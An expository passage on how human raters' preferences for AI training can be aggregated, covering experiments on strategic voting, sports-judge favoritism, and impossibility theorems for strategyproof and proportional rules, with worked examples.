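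Some profitable lies went unused because they were hard to find. The median rule in the budget experiment took the median vote for each project separately, then scaled the three amounts to add up to 100. In one group, honest votes gave medians of 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One participant wanted 20, 20 and 60. They could have got that by voting for 35, 35 and 30, which understated their support for the project they most wanted to fund. The medians would then have been 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60. No participant in this position, or in a similar one in another group, ever found the profitable lie.

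Even under averaging, the share of equilibrium votes fell to 11% in groups where some people's best vote was an extreme other than the one nearest their ideal. Van der Straeten et al. (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, found a similar limit in laboratory elections, where participants voted strategically when the calculation was easy enough and otherwise relied on rules of thumb or voted sincerely.

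None of these experiments gave dissenters extra weight. Weights that grow with dissent would give people more reason to exaggerate, because they make exaggeration more effective, as the five-rater example showed. Under other protections, such as a welfare floor, the best lie can be harder to work out. The experiments suggest that people would readily tell the simple lie of exaggerating their distance from the majority, but would often miss subtler ones.

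### When the preferences are people's own

Laboratory experiments assign participants a preferred number and tie money to it. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, studied the same question in a vote with real consequences. They invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to divide donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Each group split €100, with half of the groups using the average of the votes and half using the median. Participants received no payment, and 140 of the invited students voted.

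If people exaggerate when averaging rewards it, votes should be more spread out under averaging than under the median. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference in the spread or in the votes generally. When asked, 5 of the 74 people who voted under averaging and 6 of the 66 who voted under the median said they had not voted truthfully. Of the five under averaging, four had moved their vote in the direction that would help them, given what they expected others to do, and two had chosen the best possible vote.

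A lack of influence can't explain this restraint. Only about five people voted in each group, so one vote under averaging could move up to about €20, and most voters overestimated the effect of their vote. But they voted only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier results, and few of them probably had much at stake in the budget of a bicycle workshop. The test would also miss people who exaggerate out of habit under both rules.

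One voter's explanation shows how hard it can be to say what a true preference is. He saw no reason to think either project was better for the community, and said his real preference was an even split. But he voted to give €80 to the workshop because he would probably never use the garden. An AI rater asked which answer is "better" may face the same choice between a personal preference and a judgment about what is good for everyone.

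Professional sports judges have more at stake when they score athletes from their own country. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event where judges score each run from 0 to 100. Originally, each run's result was the average of five judges' scores. From the 2018/19 season, panels had six or occasionally seven judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted.

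A judge can still help a compatriot under the new rule, but only by a limited amount. Suppose five judges give 85, 86, 87, 88 and 89, and the sixth thinks the run deserves 87. If the sixth gives 95 instead, a plain average rises from 87 to 88.3. With trimming, the 95 drops out, but the 89 that would have dropped out now counts, so the result rises from 87 to 87.5. Any score above 89 has the same effect.

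Under plain averaging, judges gave compatriots 0.37 points more than the other judges did for the same run. They awarded the panel's highest score to a compatriot 28% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. After the change, the average bias was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The drop was not statistically significant across all the data, but it was in the men's finals, where the bias fell from 0.64 to 0.11 points.

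If the fall is real, it suggests that some of the bias was deliberate, since a judge who sincerely overrates compatriots would do so under any rule. Concern for reputation may have mattered as much as the trimming. The official results list each judge's score and, since the change, show which scores the rule discarded, so a judge who favours a compatriot too openly is easy to spot. A head judge also looks for scores that are out of line, with help from an automatic alert introduced soon after the rule change. Even before trimming, the average bias raised a compatriot's result by only about 0.07 points. These judges knew the rule and each controlled a fifth of the result, but they exaggerated far less than anonymous students playing for a few euros.

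### What an AI rater would need in order to gain

Participants in the laboratory experiments had everything they needed to benefit from lying. To do the same, a person rating AI outputs would have to care how the model behaves, know enough about the aggregation rule to choose a useful lie, and have enough influence to change the result. How far raters meet these conditions depends on who they are.

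Paid annotators often have little stake in the result, since they may never use the model they help to train and mainly want to be paid and get more work. Exaggeration can put that work at risk if a company compares its annotators with one another, and a filter for agreement like the one in HelpSteer3 may discard the exaggerated answer anyway. An annotator who copies the expected majority view to keep a job also misreports, but isn't trying to change the model, and hides dissent rather than exaggerating it. Annotators do have a stake when a question touches their own religion, politics or community. Each one may also judge many answers, which gives them more influence than a single vote would.

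Ordinary users care more about the model because they use its answers. But someone who clicks a thumbs-down button usually doesn't know whether the click will reach the training data, or how the developers will combine it with others. One user among millions also has almost no influence. A user who marks down an answer is therefore most likely just reacting to it, though a campaign that tells thousands of people what to click could have both a strategy and enough votes to make it work.

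Invited members of the public come closest to meeting all the conditions. Organisers usually choose them because their views matter, and have good reason to tell them how those views will be used. Their panels are also small compared with a user base, and a scoring rule like the one in OpenAI's CoVal study can give a lot of weight to a criterion that only one member rated.

The number of participants matters a lot under averaging. Each member of a group of 21 has about 5% of the total weight, which was enough for widespread exaggeration in the laboratory. In a panel of 1,000, one person has 0.1%, and 48 people would have to act together to reach the same 5%. If the rule gives the people acting together a weight of 2.5 each and everyone else 1, 20 people are enough.

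Strategic rating is probably rare today, because most raters have little to gain and don't know the rule. An and Du point out that many machine learning systems combine people's preferences "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny", so even the developers may never have written the rule down. Raters also rarely see how the model changes in response to their answers, and in the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, exaggeration did not increase until participants saw results. The campus vote suggests that many people will vote sincerely even when they know a simple rule and have plenty of influence.

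These protections could weaken as feedback becomes more public. A developer who publishes the rule so that outsiders can judge its fairness also tells raters how to exploit it. If the same panel meets before each new version of a model, its members can see what their earlier answers achieved. Political and religious groups that care about a model's answers can give raters a motive to exaggerate, and they can also solve the problems that individuals in the laboratory failed to solve. One organiser with a computer could have found the vote for 35, 35 and 30 and shared it with everyone else.

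Strategic rating is therefore most likely in a small invited panel that knows the rule, sees the results between rounds and decides questions on which organised groups disagree. Developers also have the most reason to protect minority views in such a panel, because they invited its members to speak for themselves or their communities. They could test for exaggeration by explaining the weighting rule to a randomly chosen half of the panel before anyone answers. If that half gave more extreme answers than the rest, knowledge of the rule would be the likely cause.

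## Can one rule protect minorities, waste nothing and reward honesty?

A developer worried about exaggeration could look for a rule under which no one gains by lying. Voting theorists have searched for such rules for half a century and have mostly proved that none exists with the other properties people want. Whether minority protection causes this impossibility depends on what people report and what kind of outcome the rule produces.

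### Majority rules are manipulable too

The best-known result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and pick a single winner without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always pick one fixed person's favourite among the options that can win.

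The theorem holds only under certain conditions. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win. The theorem also doesn't cover random dictatorship, because that rule uses chance. But the theorem isn't specific to rules that protect minorities, and it applies just as much to rules that favor majorities.

Take the rule that picks whichever option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Three raters rank three outputs:

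| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No output beats both of the others, so the rule needs some other way to choose. Say it picks A, which rater 2 likes least. If rater 2 claims to rank C first and B second, C beats both other outputs and wins, and rater 2 prefers C to A. The same problem arises whichever output the rule picks, because one rater ranks that output last and can get their second choice by claiming that choice is their first.

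Removing protection for minorities therefore doesn't make a rule honest in general, as the Borda example for standard RLHF also showed.

A reward model's scores rank all the outputs rather than only picking a winner. A result from February 2026 rules out most of the hope that returning a whole ranking would stop people from gaining by lying. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that people want the final ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs of options as possible. It covers every rule that treats all people alike and never reverses a pair on which everyone agrees. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes gain by lying if there are at least five options and an even number of people, or four options and a number of people divisible by four.

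The proof came from a computer search. For two people and five options, the question becomes a logical formula with about 228,000 variables, and a program showed in under a minute that no assignment satisfies it. Isabelle, a separate proof checker, then verified the whole theorem. The restriction to even numbers of people matters, since the same search found rules that pass all the tests with four options and three or five people. But it would be strange to rely on a panel having the right number of members.

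Lederer also gives an example of a lie that helps the person who tells it under the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the reports. Five people rank four options, and one of them truly ranks them b, c, d, a. Honest reports produce d, a, b, c, which agrees with that person on two of the six pairs. If they falsely put c ahead of b, the result is c, d, a, b, which agrees with them on three. They gain by this measure even though b, their favourite, drops from third place to last. They would also gain if they cared only about which option came first, since they prefer c to d. Judging rankings by first place alone wouldn't remove the problem in general, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then applies.

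When the majority preferences on all pairs of options form a consistent ranking, it seems natural to require the rule to return that ranking. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule can meet this requirement with at least four options and at least nine people, except possibly for four group sizes between 10 and 16, where the question remains open.

### Free riding on what others will vote for

The results change when people only divide the options into those they like and those they don't. Suppose raters are choosing three of four proposed guidelines, a, b, c and d, for a model. Each rater approves as many as they wish and cares only about how many of their approved guidelines the developer adopts.

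Approval voting adopts the three guidelines with the most approvals, and it is strategyproof here. Withholding approval from a guideline you like can only hurt its chances, and approving one you dislike can only help it. But the majority can choose all three. If five raters approve a, b and c, and four approve only d, approval voting adopts a, b and c, and the four get nothing they approved. Since a rule that favors the majority can reward honesty, the question is whether protecting minorities requires giving anything up.

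Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) protects minorities by giving less weight to each additional adopted guideline that a rater approves. A set of guidelines scores 1 for each rater who approves one guideline in it, 1 + 1/2 for each who approves two, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 for each who approves three. PAV adopts the set with the highest total. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) shows how to exploit PAV when three of five raters approve guidelines a, b and c and the other two approve a, b and d.

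If everyone is honest, adopting a, b and c gives the first three raters 1.83 points each and the other two 1.5 each, for a total of 8.5. If the last rater instead claims to approve only d, the totals change as follows:

| Guidelines adopted | Honest reports | Last rater reports only d |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **8.5** | 7 |
| a, b, d | 8.17 | **7.33** |
| a, c, d | 7.5 | 7 |
| b, c, d | 7.5 | 7 |

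The lie replaces c with d and leaves a and b in place, so the last rater has three approved guidelines instead of two.

This is free riding, because hiding a and b makes the last rater appear to have nothing. Replacing c with d takes 1/3 of a point from each of the first three raters, or 1 in all. With honest reports, it gives the other two only 1/3 each, so PAV keeps c. After the lie, d appears to be the last rater's first success and counts for a full point, which raises the total gain to 1.33, enough to replace c. PAV has no reliable way to distinguish this rater from someone the majority really has excluded.

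If everyone uses the same strategy, it can backfire. Suppose the first three raters report only c and the other two report only d. PAV adopts c and d, then has to fill the last place with a guideline that nobody reported. If it picks a, every rater ends up with two guidelines they like. Honest reports would have led PAV to adopt b, which all five raters like, giving three raters a third guideline they like and leaving the other two no worse off.

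Peters notes that PAV never rewards a rater for only adding approvals. The danger is that raters will hide their support for options they approve of, and other well-known proportional rules have the same weakness.

### Why no proportional rule avoids it

Peters proves that no cleverer formula would solve the problem. The theorem applies when there are at least three seats (places to fill), more options than seats, and a number of people divisible by the number of seats. Under those conditions no rule that always returns a single set of winners meets all three of these requirements:

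- **Proportionality.** Suppose people fall into separate camps, with the same approvals within a camp and no approvals in common between camps. If a camp contains at least one person in k, where k is the number of seats, and approves just one option, that option wins a seat.
- **Strategyproofness.** Nobody can drop options from their ballot and thereby keep every approved winner they had while gaining another.
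- **Weak efficiency.** An option that nobody approves doesn't win a seat if enough other options have support.

These conditions are very mild. The proportionality condition applies only to groups that most clearly deserve a seat, and the strategyproofness condition rules out only free riding.

The core of the proof uses three people, four options and three seats, so exactly one option loses. Person 1 approves a and b, person 2 approves only c, and person 3 approves only d. Proportionality gives c and d a seat each, and a or b gets the last one. Say it goes to a. (If it goes to b, the same argument works with the letters swapped.)

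If person 2 now approves a as well as c, the winners must still be a, c and d. Otherwise person 2 would have only one approved winner, and could get both a and c by hiding their approval of a.

Next, suppose person 1 approves only b. Proportionality now requires seats for b and d, which leaves one for a or c. If a got the last seat, person 1 could have gained by lying in the previous step, when they approved both a and b but only a had a seat. So the last seat goes to c.

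Repeating this pair of moves produces a chain in which each row forces the next:

| Person 1 approves | Person 2 approves | Person 3 approves | Last seat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | c | d | a |
| b | a, c | d | c |
| b | a | c, d | d |
| b | a, d | c | a |
| b | d | a, c | c |
| b | c, d | a | d |
| b | c | a, d | a |

Suppose person 1 in the final row approves a again as well as b. By the same reasoning as before, the winners are still a, b and c, so person 3 gets a but not d. But if person 3 hides their approval of a, the ballots match those in the first row, where a, c and d win. Person 3 therefore gets both a and d by free riding, so no rule can meet all the requirements. Peters extends the result to larger elections by adding copies of people, options that nobody approves, and further seats.

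The theorem doesn't cover every case. Approval voting meets all the requirements when there is one seat, or when there are two seats and an odd number of people. For three or more seats, when the number of people isn't a multiple of the number of seats, a computer search found rules that work in small cases, though nobody has a simple description of them. A slightly stronger proportionality condition requires an option to win whenever more than 1/(k + 1) of the people approve only that option, where k is the number of seats. Under this condition, if there are three or more seats, no rule works for any group of at least k² people. With three seats, that means every group of nine or more.

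Letting an option fill several seats doesn't help much. A developer might ask raters which styles they approve, then choose twelve example answers to train on, with any number in the same style. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, with parties in the role of styles. There was reason to hope that a rule could be both proportional and strategyproof here, because the two properties are compatible when each person may approve only one party, and also when the outcome can be a lottery.

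They still found that no strategyproof rule that treats people alike can give every party seats in line with the number of people who approve only that party, if there are at least three seats, at least four parties, and a number of people divisible by twice the number of seats. The proof needs no efficiency condition, but it uses a stricter test of honesty than Peters does, since no false ballot may win a person more seats. An exception arises when the number of seats is a multiple of the number of people, because each person can then fill an equal number of seats as they like. For example, a panel of six could fill twelve seats by choosing two example answers each, but a panel of 1,200 has too many people to divide twelve seats this way.

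Delemazure and colleagues also try a weaker goal, removing the incentive to lie only for people who would otherwise have no approved party in any seat. Most common rules fail even this test. Chamberlin-Courant passes. It maximises the number of people with at least one approved party in a seat, but gives no credit for a second or third, so it doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size.

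An impossibility theorem shows that someone can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) reports experiments that counted the elections in which at least one voter could gain by lying. Such elections were least common under rules close to approval voting, more common under proportional rules, and most common under rules that give small groups more than their proportional share. This is direct evidence of a conflict between protecting minorities and resisting manipulation, though the experiments measured only how often people could gain, not how much.

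Free riding also depends on shared tastes. Lackner and Skowron report a proof by Sirin Botan that when people divide into camps that approve none of the same options, nobody can gain under PAV or related rules by hiding approvals or adding false ones. If two groups of raters agree on nothing, neither can rely on the other to secure an option it likes but hides its approval of. The incentive to free ride is greatest where a minority shares most of the majority's views and differs on a few points, as the last rater does in the guidelines example.

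### Sharing time instead of seats

A model's policy can produce different outputs at different times, so it doesn't have to leave anyone out. Suppose each person approves some of the possible outputs, and their utility is the share of the time that the model produces one they approve. Three goals then seem reasonable. The outcome should be efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The rule should be strategyproof. And each of the n people should have a utility of at least 1/n, as if everyone controlled an equal share of the model's time.

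Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, proved that no rule can do all three if it also treats all people alike and all options alike. Their proof needed at least five people and 17 options. They suspected that the result would still hold if the 1/n guarantee were weakened to a promise of some share above zero for everyone.

They were right. In a talk on a theorem from 2021, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, give a short proof for five people and four options, which needs only two sets of ballots:

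| | Honest ballots | Person 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a | a |
| Person 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Person 3 | a, d | a, d |
| Person 4 | b, c | b, c |
| Person 5 | a, b | b, d |

With honest ballots, swapping b and c only makes persons 2 and 5 trade places, so a rule that treats all people equally and all options equally must give b and c equal time. Person 4 must get something, so both b and c get some time. Person 5 doesn't approve c, so their utility is below 1.

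After the lie, c and d are in mirror-image positions and must get equal time. Any time spent on them is wasteful, because moving a little time from c to a, and the same amount from d to b, helps person 1 and leaves everyone else as well off, according to the ballots. An efficient rule therefore gives c and d nothing and divides all the time between a and b. Person 5 truly likes both, so the lie raises their utility to 1.

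With six people, Brandl and colleagues no longer need to assume that the rule treats people or options alike, though that proof uses 386 sets of ballots. It also counts only dramatic gains, where a person goes from no satisfaction to some, or from partial satisfaction to complete. So the impossibility doesn't depend on gains too small for anyone to bother pursuing.

Asking raters for more detail wouldn't avoid the problem either. A rule that accepts ratings from 0 to 10 must also handle people who rate each option either 0 or 10. If it met all three goals for everyone, it would meet them for those people too, which the theorem rules out.

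*Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy, 2015) proposes a group version of the fairness goal, in which every subgroup has a fair chance that at least one of its members will like the result. This goal is compatible with efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment if there are at most four people or at most three options, but not otherwise. The goals are also compatible when each person approves only one option. A rule can then give each option time in proportion to its support. No time is wasted, and nobody can do better by naming an option they don't like. As with free riding, the conflict comes from overlapping tastes. Efficiency requires the rule to make use of options that several people like, and people can then gain by hiding that they like them.

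### The egalitarian rule, with and without exclusion

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives an example of how this happens under the egalitarian rule, a maximin rule that raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. In a group of three, person 1 likes a and b, person 2 likes only b, and person 3 likes only c.

When everyone reports honestly, the rule doesn't use a, because everyone who likes a also likes b. It spends half the time on b and half on c, and each person has a utility of 1/2. If person 1 claims to like only a, no two people appear to like the same option, so each option gets a third of the time.

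| | Everyone honest | Person 1 claims to like only a |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Person 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Person 1 enjoys both the third of the time given to a and the third given to b, which they pretended not to like. The lowest utility, which the rule is meant to raise, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The lie also creates waste, because moving a's time to b would help person 2 without hurting anyone.

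Aziz and colleagues show that the lie no longer helps if the organisers can keep people away from whatever they claim to dislike. If person 1 were barred from b, they would enjoy only the third of the time spent on a, which is less than the 1/2 they get by being honest. More generally, under the egalitarian rule, claiming to like extra options never helps, and with exclusion, hiding an option you like never helps either. The rule is then efficient and gives everyone a 1/n share, and honesty is always the best strategy. Exclusion doesn't harm honest people, since it only keeps them from things they don't want.

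Whether exclusion is possible depends on the service. A cable television company can block a channel for households that said they had no interest in it, but an over-the-air station can't block individual households. A club can turn members away from meetings they said they couldn't attend.

A shared AI model is usually more like the broadcast station, because everyone who uses it gets answers from the same policy. If a rater falsely claims to dislike gentle answers, the developer can't stop them from enjoying the gentle answers that other raters secured, unless it links each rater's reports to their account and filters what that account receives. A developer able to do that could often give users different versions of the model instead, which would leave less to compromise over. Exclusion also doesn't work on raters who care about what the model tells other people. Someone who wants the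 model to describe their religion respectfully to strangers benefits from those answers without seeing them.

### Which goal each rule gives up

Four well-known rules for dividing time each achieve two of the three goals. The utilitarian rule gives all the time to the most approved option, or splits it between options that tie. The conditional utilitarian rule, which is related to random dictatorship, gives each person an equal share of the time and assigns that share to the most popular option they approve. The Nash rule maximises the product of everyone's utilities. It never leaves anyone with zero utility, because that would make the product zero.

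| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | At least 1/n for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No, unless exclusion is possible | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer can therefore protect minorities and reward honesty at the same time, but only by accepting some waste.

Neither the egalitarian rule nor the Nash rule is strategyproof, and they protect minorities in different ways. If 90 people approve only a and 10 approve only b, the egalitarian rule splits the time equally between a and b, because it treats a group of people with identical preferences as one person. The Nash rule gives a 90% of the time and b 10%, so it better suits a developer who wants minorities to have influence in proportion to their numbers.

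The Nash rule rewards free riding too. In the five-person example above, person 5 has a utility of about 0.87 if everyone is honest. By hiding their approval of a and reporting only b, they raise it to 1, which lowers the utility of persons 1, 2 and 3. But Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that a lie can at most double a person's utility under the Nash rule, whereas under the egalitarian rule the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of options.

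## Which rules give minorities a share and keep honesty the best strategy?

A developer who accepts some waste can choose among several rules that give minorities a share and never reward lying. Different rules suit different kinds of decision. When the decision is a single number on a scale, a small change to the median is enough.

### Choosing one number

Suppose raters are again deciding how cautious a model should be with medical questions, from 0 to 1, and each prefers a result closer to their own ideal. If the result is the median report, exaggerating doesn't move it, as in the laboratory experiments. Reporting a value on the other side of the median can only move the result further from the rater's ideal or leave it unchanged, so honesty is always the best strategy.

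But the median can fail to reflect the views of almost half of the raters. If 51 want 0 and 49 want 1, the result is 0, just as it would be if all 100 wanted 0.

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules keep honesty the best strategy. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) states his theorem for rules that treat all raters alike and whose result never jumps when a report changes slightly. With n raters, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their reports and n + 1 fixed votes, which the designer chooses before anyone reports.

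Take five raters who want 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and add fixed votes at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In order, the eleven numbers are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, **0.4**, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, 1

The median is now 0.4, which is the minority's share of the raters. Without the fixed votes it would be 0.

Only evenly spaced fixed votes make the median proportional. If k of the n raters report 1 and the rest report 0, the median is the fixed vote with exactly k other fixed votes ranked below it. A proportional rule has to return k/n in that case, so the fixed votes must be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1.

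In other words, the result is the highest level y such that at least a fraction y of the raters want y or more. Two raters in five can therefore raise the result to 0.4 but no further, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. If those two wanted 0.7 instead of 1, the result would still be 0.4, even if they reported 1.

The same ceiling limits how much protection the rule gives. In the earlier example, four raters wanted 0.4 and one wanted 0.7. One rater in five can raise the result to 0.2 at most, and the other four have already put it above that, so the result is 0.4 and the dissenter has no effect. Averaging honest reports would have given 0.46. The rule does much more for a minority facing a majority at the far end of the scale than for a dissenter facing a moderate majority.

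A designer can raise the ceiling for a known group by giving its members more weight. If the two minority raters in the first example count double, they hold four sevenths of the total weight, and the result rises from 0.4 to 0.57. Honesty is still the best strategy because nobody's report affects anybody's weight, whereas with weights that grow with dissent, raters could gain extra influence by submitting extreme reports.

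### What happens when everyone exaggerates

Plain averaging rewards exaggeration, but if everyone exaggerates as much as helps them, the result is the same as with evenly spaced fixed votes. Renault and Trannoy (2003) proved in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that averaging has only one equilibrium result, where nobody can gain by changing their report alone. At that result, everyone who wants more reports 1, everyone who wants less reports 0, and only people whose ideal is exactly the result may report something in between.

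For example, when four raters want 0.4 and one wants 0.7, the dissenter reports 1 and the other four can each report 0.25, which brings the average to 0.4. The table compares the rules for this and three other sets of ideals.

| Ideals | Median | Average, all honest | Average, all strategic | Median with fixed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
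| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last two columns always match. With five equal raters, the fixed votes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are the averages that result when one, two, three or four people report 1 and the rest report 0. The median with fixed votes therefore gives the same result as averaging strategically exaggerated reports, but nobody has to exaggerate.

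In the last row, the two raters who want 0.8 and 0.9 are worse off than under the plain median, while those who want 0.2 and 0.3 are better off. With equal weights, the equilibrium is never further from the middle of the scale than the plain median is, so it helps people on the side for which the median gives the worst results. Renault and Trannoy prove that a minority above the median is sure to gain if its share of the weight is between the median result and the minority's own median ideal.

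Averaging rules of this kind already exist in tax systems. Renault and Trannoy cite Spain, where taxpayers could direct up to 3% of their income tax to the Catholic Church. Each taxpayer's choice is weighted by their share of the total tax, and the 3% limit keeps a wealthy minority from moving the result too far.

People can reach the equilibrium without calculating it. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, proved that if participants keep switching to their best reply to one another's reports, the reports settle at an equilibrium from any starting point. This is consistent with the behavior of the laboratory groups in which extreme votes became more common once participants saw the results.

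A developer could therefore use a plain average and let raters exaggerate to influence it, but that would penalise honest raters. In the second row of the table, the two minority raters get only 0.28 if they report their true ideal of 0.7. The median with fixed votes gives honest raters the same result as skilled exaggerators, and it gives the developer informative reports.

People may still misreport their views under the plain median. Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that if everyone reports the same number, nobody can change the result alone, even if they all dislike it. Honesty then gains them nothing, as was true of many votes under the median in the experiments.

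### Dividing a budget

Some decisions set several numbers that must add up to a fixed total, such as the shares of a training set that go to formal, friendly and humorous answers. Taking a separate median for each share usually gives the wrong total. Scaling the medians to fit the total can reward lies, as the vote for 35, 35 and 30 in the budget experiment showed.

Freeman and colleagues instead adjust the fixed votes. All of them start at 0 and move up together, evenly spaced, until the medians add up to 1. Three raters might want these shares:

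| | Formal | Friendly | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Result** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The process stops when the fixed votes reach 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For formal answers, the seven numbers are then 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, with a median of 0.4. The medians for the other two styles are 0.4 and 0.2, so the three medians add up to 1.

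Freeman and colleagues prove that a rater can never gain by lying to change where the fixed votes stop, provided that raters judge a result by adding up how far each share is from the one they want. Suppose the fixed votes stay still while a rater switches from the truth to a lie. Any median that changes moves away from what the rater wants. The fixed votes then have to shift to restore the total, and this second movement may help the rater, but never by more than the first one hurt.

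When each rater wants the whole budget to go to a single option, each option's share of the budget equals the share of raters who favor it. The rule also has an equilibrium interpretation like the one for averaging. Suppose each rater can spend up to one credit on each option, and the budget is divided in proportion to spending. If all the raters spend strategically, the only equilibrium result is the one this rule produces from honest reports.

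The rule is not efficient, as the three-rater example shows. Moving 0.1 from humorous to friendly answers would cut the total distance between the result and what rater 2 wants from 0.4 to 0.2. For raters 1 and 3, the change would bring one share closer to what they want and move another away by the same amount, so neither would be worse off. The rule can't make this improvement without giving up one of its other properties. In the family of rules that Freeman and colleagues study, the only efficient one minimises the total distance to all the raters' wishes. If 100 people want everything spent on one option and 99 want everything spent on another, that rule gives the 99 nothing.

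Rules outside the family don't help much. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategyproof rules outside the family, but also proved that the family's known limits on fairness apply to every continuous strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike and all options alike. In *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025) report a 2024 proof that no rule can be efficient, strategyproof and proportional when raters judge results by total distance, though a rule can be all three under another model of what raters want.

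Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues also show that when the result must be in whole numbers, the available strategyproof rules depend on whether raters may ask for fractions. Suppose a developer has twelve example answers to divide among three styles and can't split an example. If raters may ask for fractions, such as 4.5 examples of one style, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every possible division are dictatorships. If raters may ask only for whole numbers, some strategyproof rules satisfy a weak form of proportionality, but none satisfy stronger forms based on the rules for electing committees.

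### Drawing a rater at random

Random dictatorship works for any set of options, including the many choices between outputs that don't fit on a scale or divide like a budget. A person's report matters only if they are drawn, and in that case they want their true favourite chosen. Lying can't make them more likely to be drawn.

If raters like several options equally, random dictatorship needs a way to choose among them. The conditional utilitarian rule chooses by popularity. Each rater controls an equal share of the time, which goes to whichever of their approved options has the most approvals overall and is split if there is a tie. An honest rater's own share always goes to something they like, so misreporting could help them only by changing how other raters' shares are used. But hiding an approval can shift those shares away from an option the rater likes, and adding a false one can shift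 them toward an option the rater dislikes.

Aziz and colleagues prove that if 10% of raters have identical preferences, this rule gives them what they like at least 10% of the time, and the same proportional guarantee holds for groups of any size. Taking part also makes every rater strictly better off, unless they would have been fully satisfied without voting. The egalitarian rule lacks this second property, because a rater whose preferences exactly match another's can abstain without changing the result.

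The fair-share impossibility means that the rule must sometimes waste time. It does so on the ballots that person 5's lie produced in the proof of that result:

| Rater | Approves | Share of time they like | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | a, c | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | a, d | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | b, c | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | b, d | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Raters 1, 2 and 3 put their time on a, the most popular option. Rater 4 splits theirs equally between b and c, which are tied, and rater 5 does the same with b and d. The result is 0.6 for a, 0.2 for b, and 0.1 each for c and d. The last column shows the effect of the improvement from the proof, which moves c's time to a and d's time to b.

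Random priority, an older rule, wastes more in this example. It puts the raters in a random order. The first rater rules out every option they dislike, and each later rater does the same unless that would leave no options. Rater 1 gets 0.47 of the time they could enjoy, compared with 0.6 under the conditional utilitarian rule. Aziz and colleagues prove that the conditional utilitarian rule always gives at least as much total utility as random priority.

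The waste was small in their simulations with few raters, but the maximum possible waste grows with the panel. In their constructed example with 1,000 raters, a different division of time would make everyone about three and a half times better off. The example relies on preferences that overlap in an unusually regular pattern, so real panels are unlikely to come close to that much waste.

### Replacing the lottery with one model

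Running a lottery over raters for every answer would be awkward and might require training a separate version of the model for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give every rater the same welfare as the lottery would. They show this by describing a model through its effects instead of its internal settings.

In their framework, the model repeatedly chooses between two answers. Each answer has a list of features, such as how blunt or detailed it is, and each rater places a fixed value on each feature. The effects of a model are then summarised by its impact vector:

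ψ = average over all questions of (features of first answer − features of second answer) × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the first answer. Rater n's welfare, compared with a model that flips a coin, is the sum over all features of the feature's entry in the impact vector ψ times the value the rater places on that feature. Two models with the same ψ are therefore equally good for every rater, even if their internals differ.

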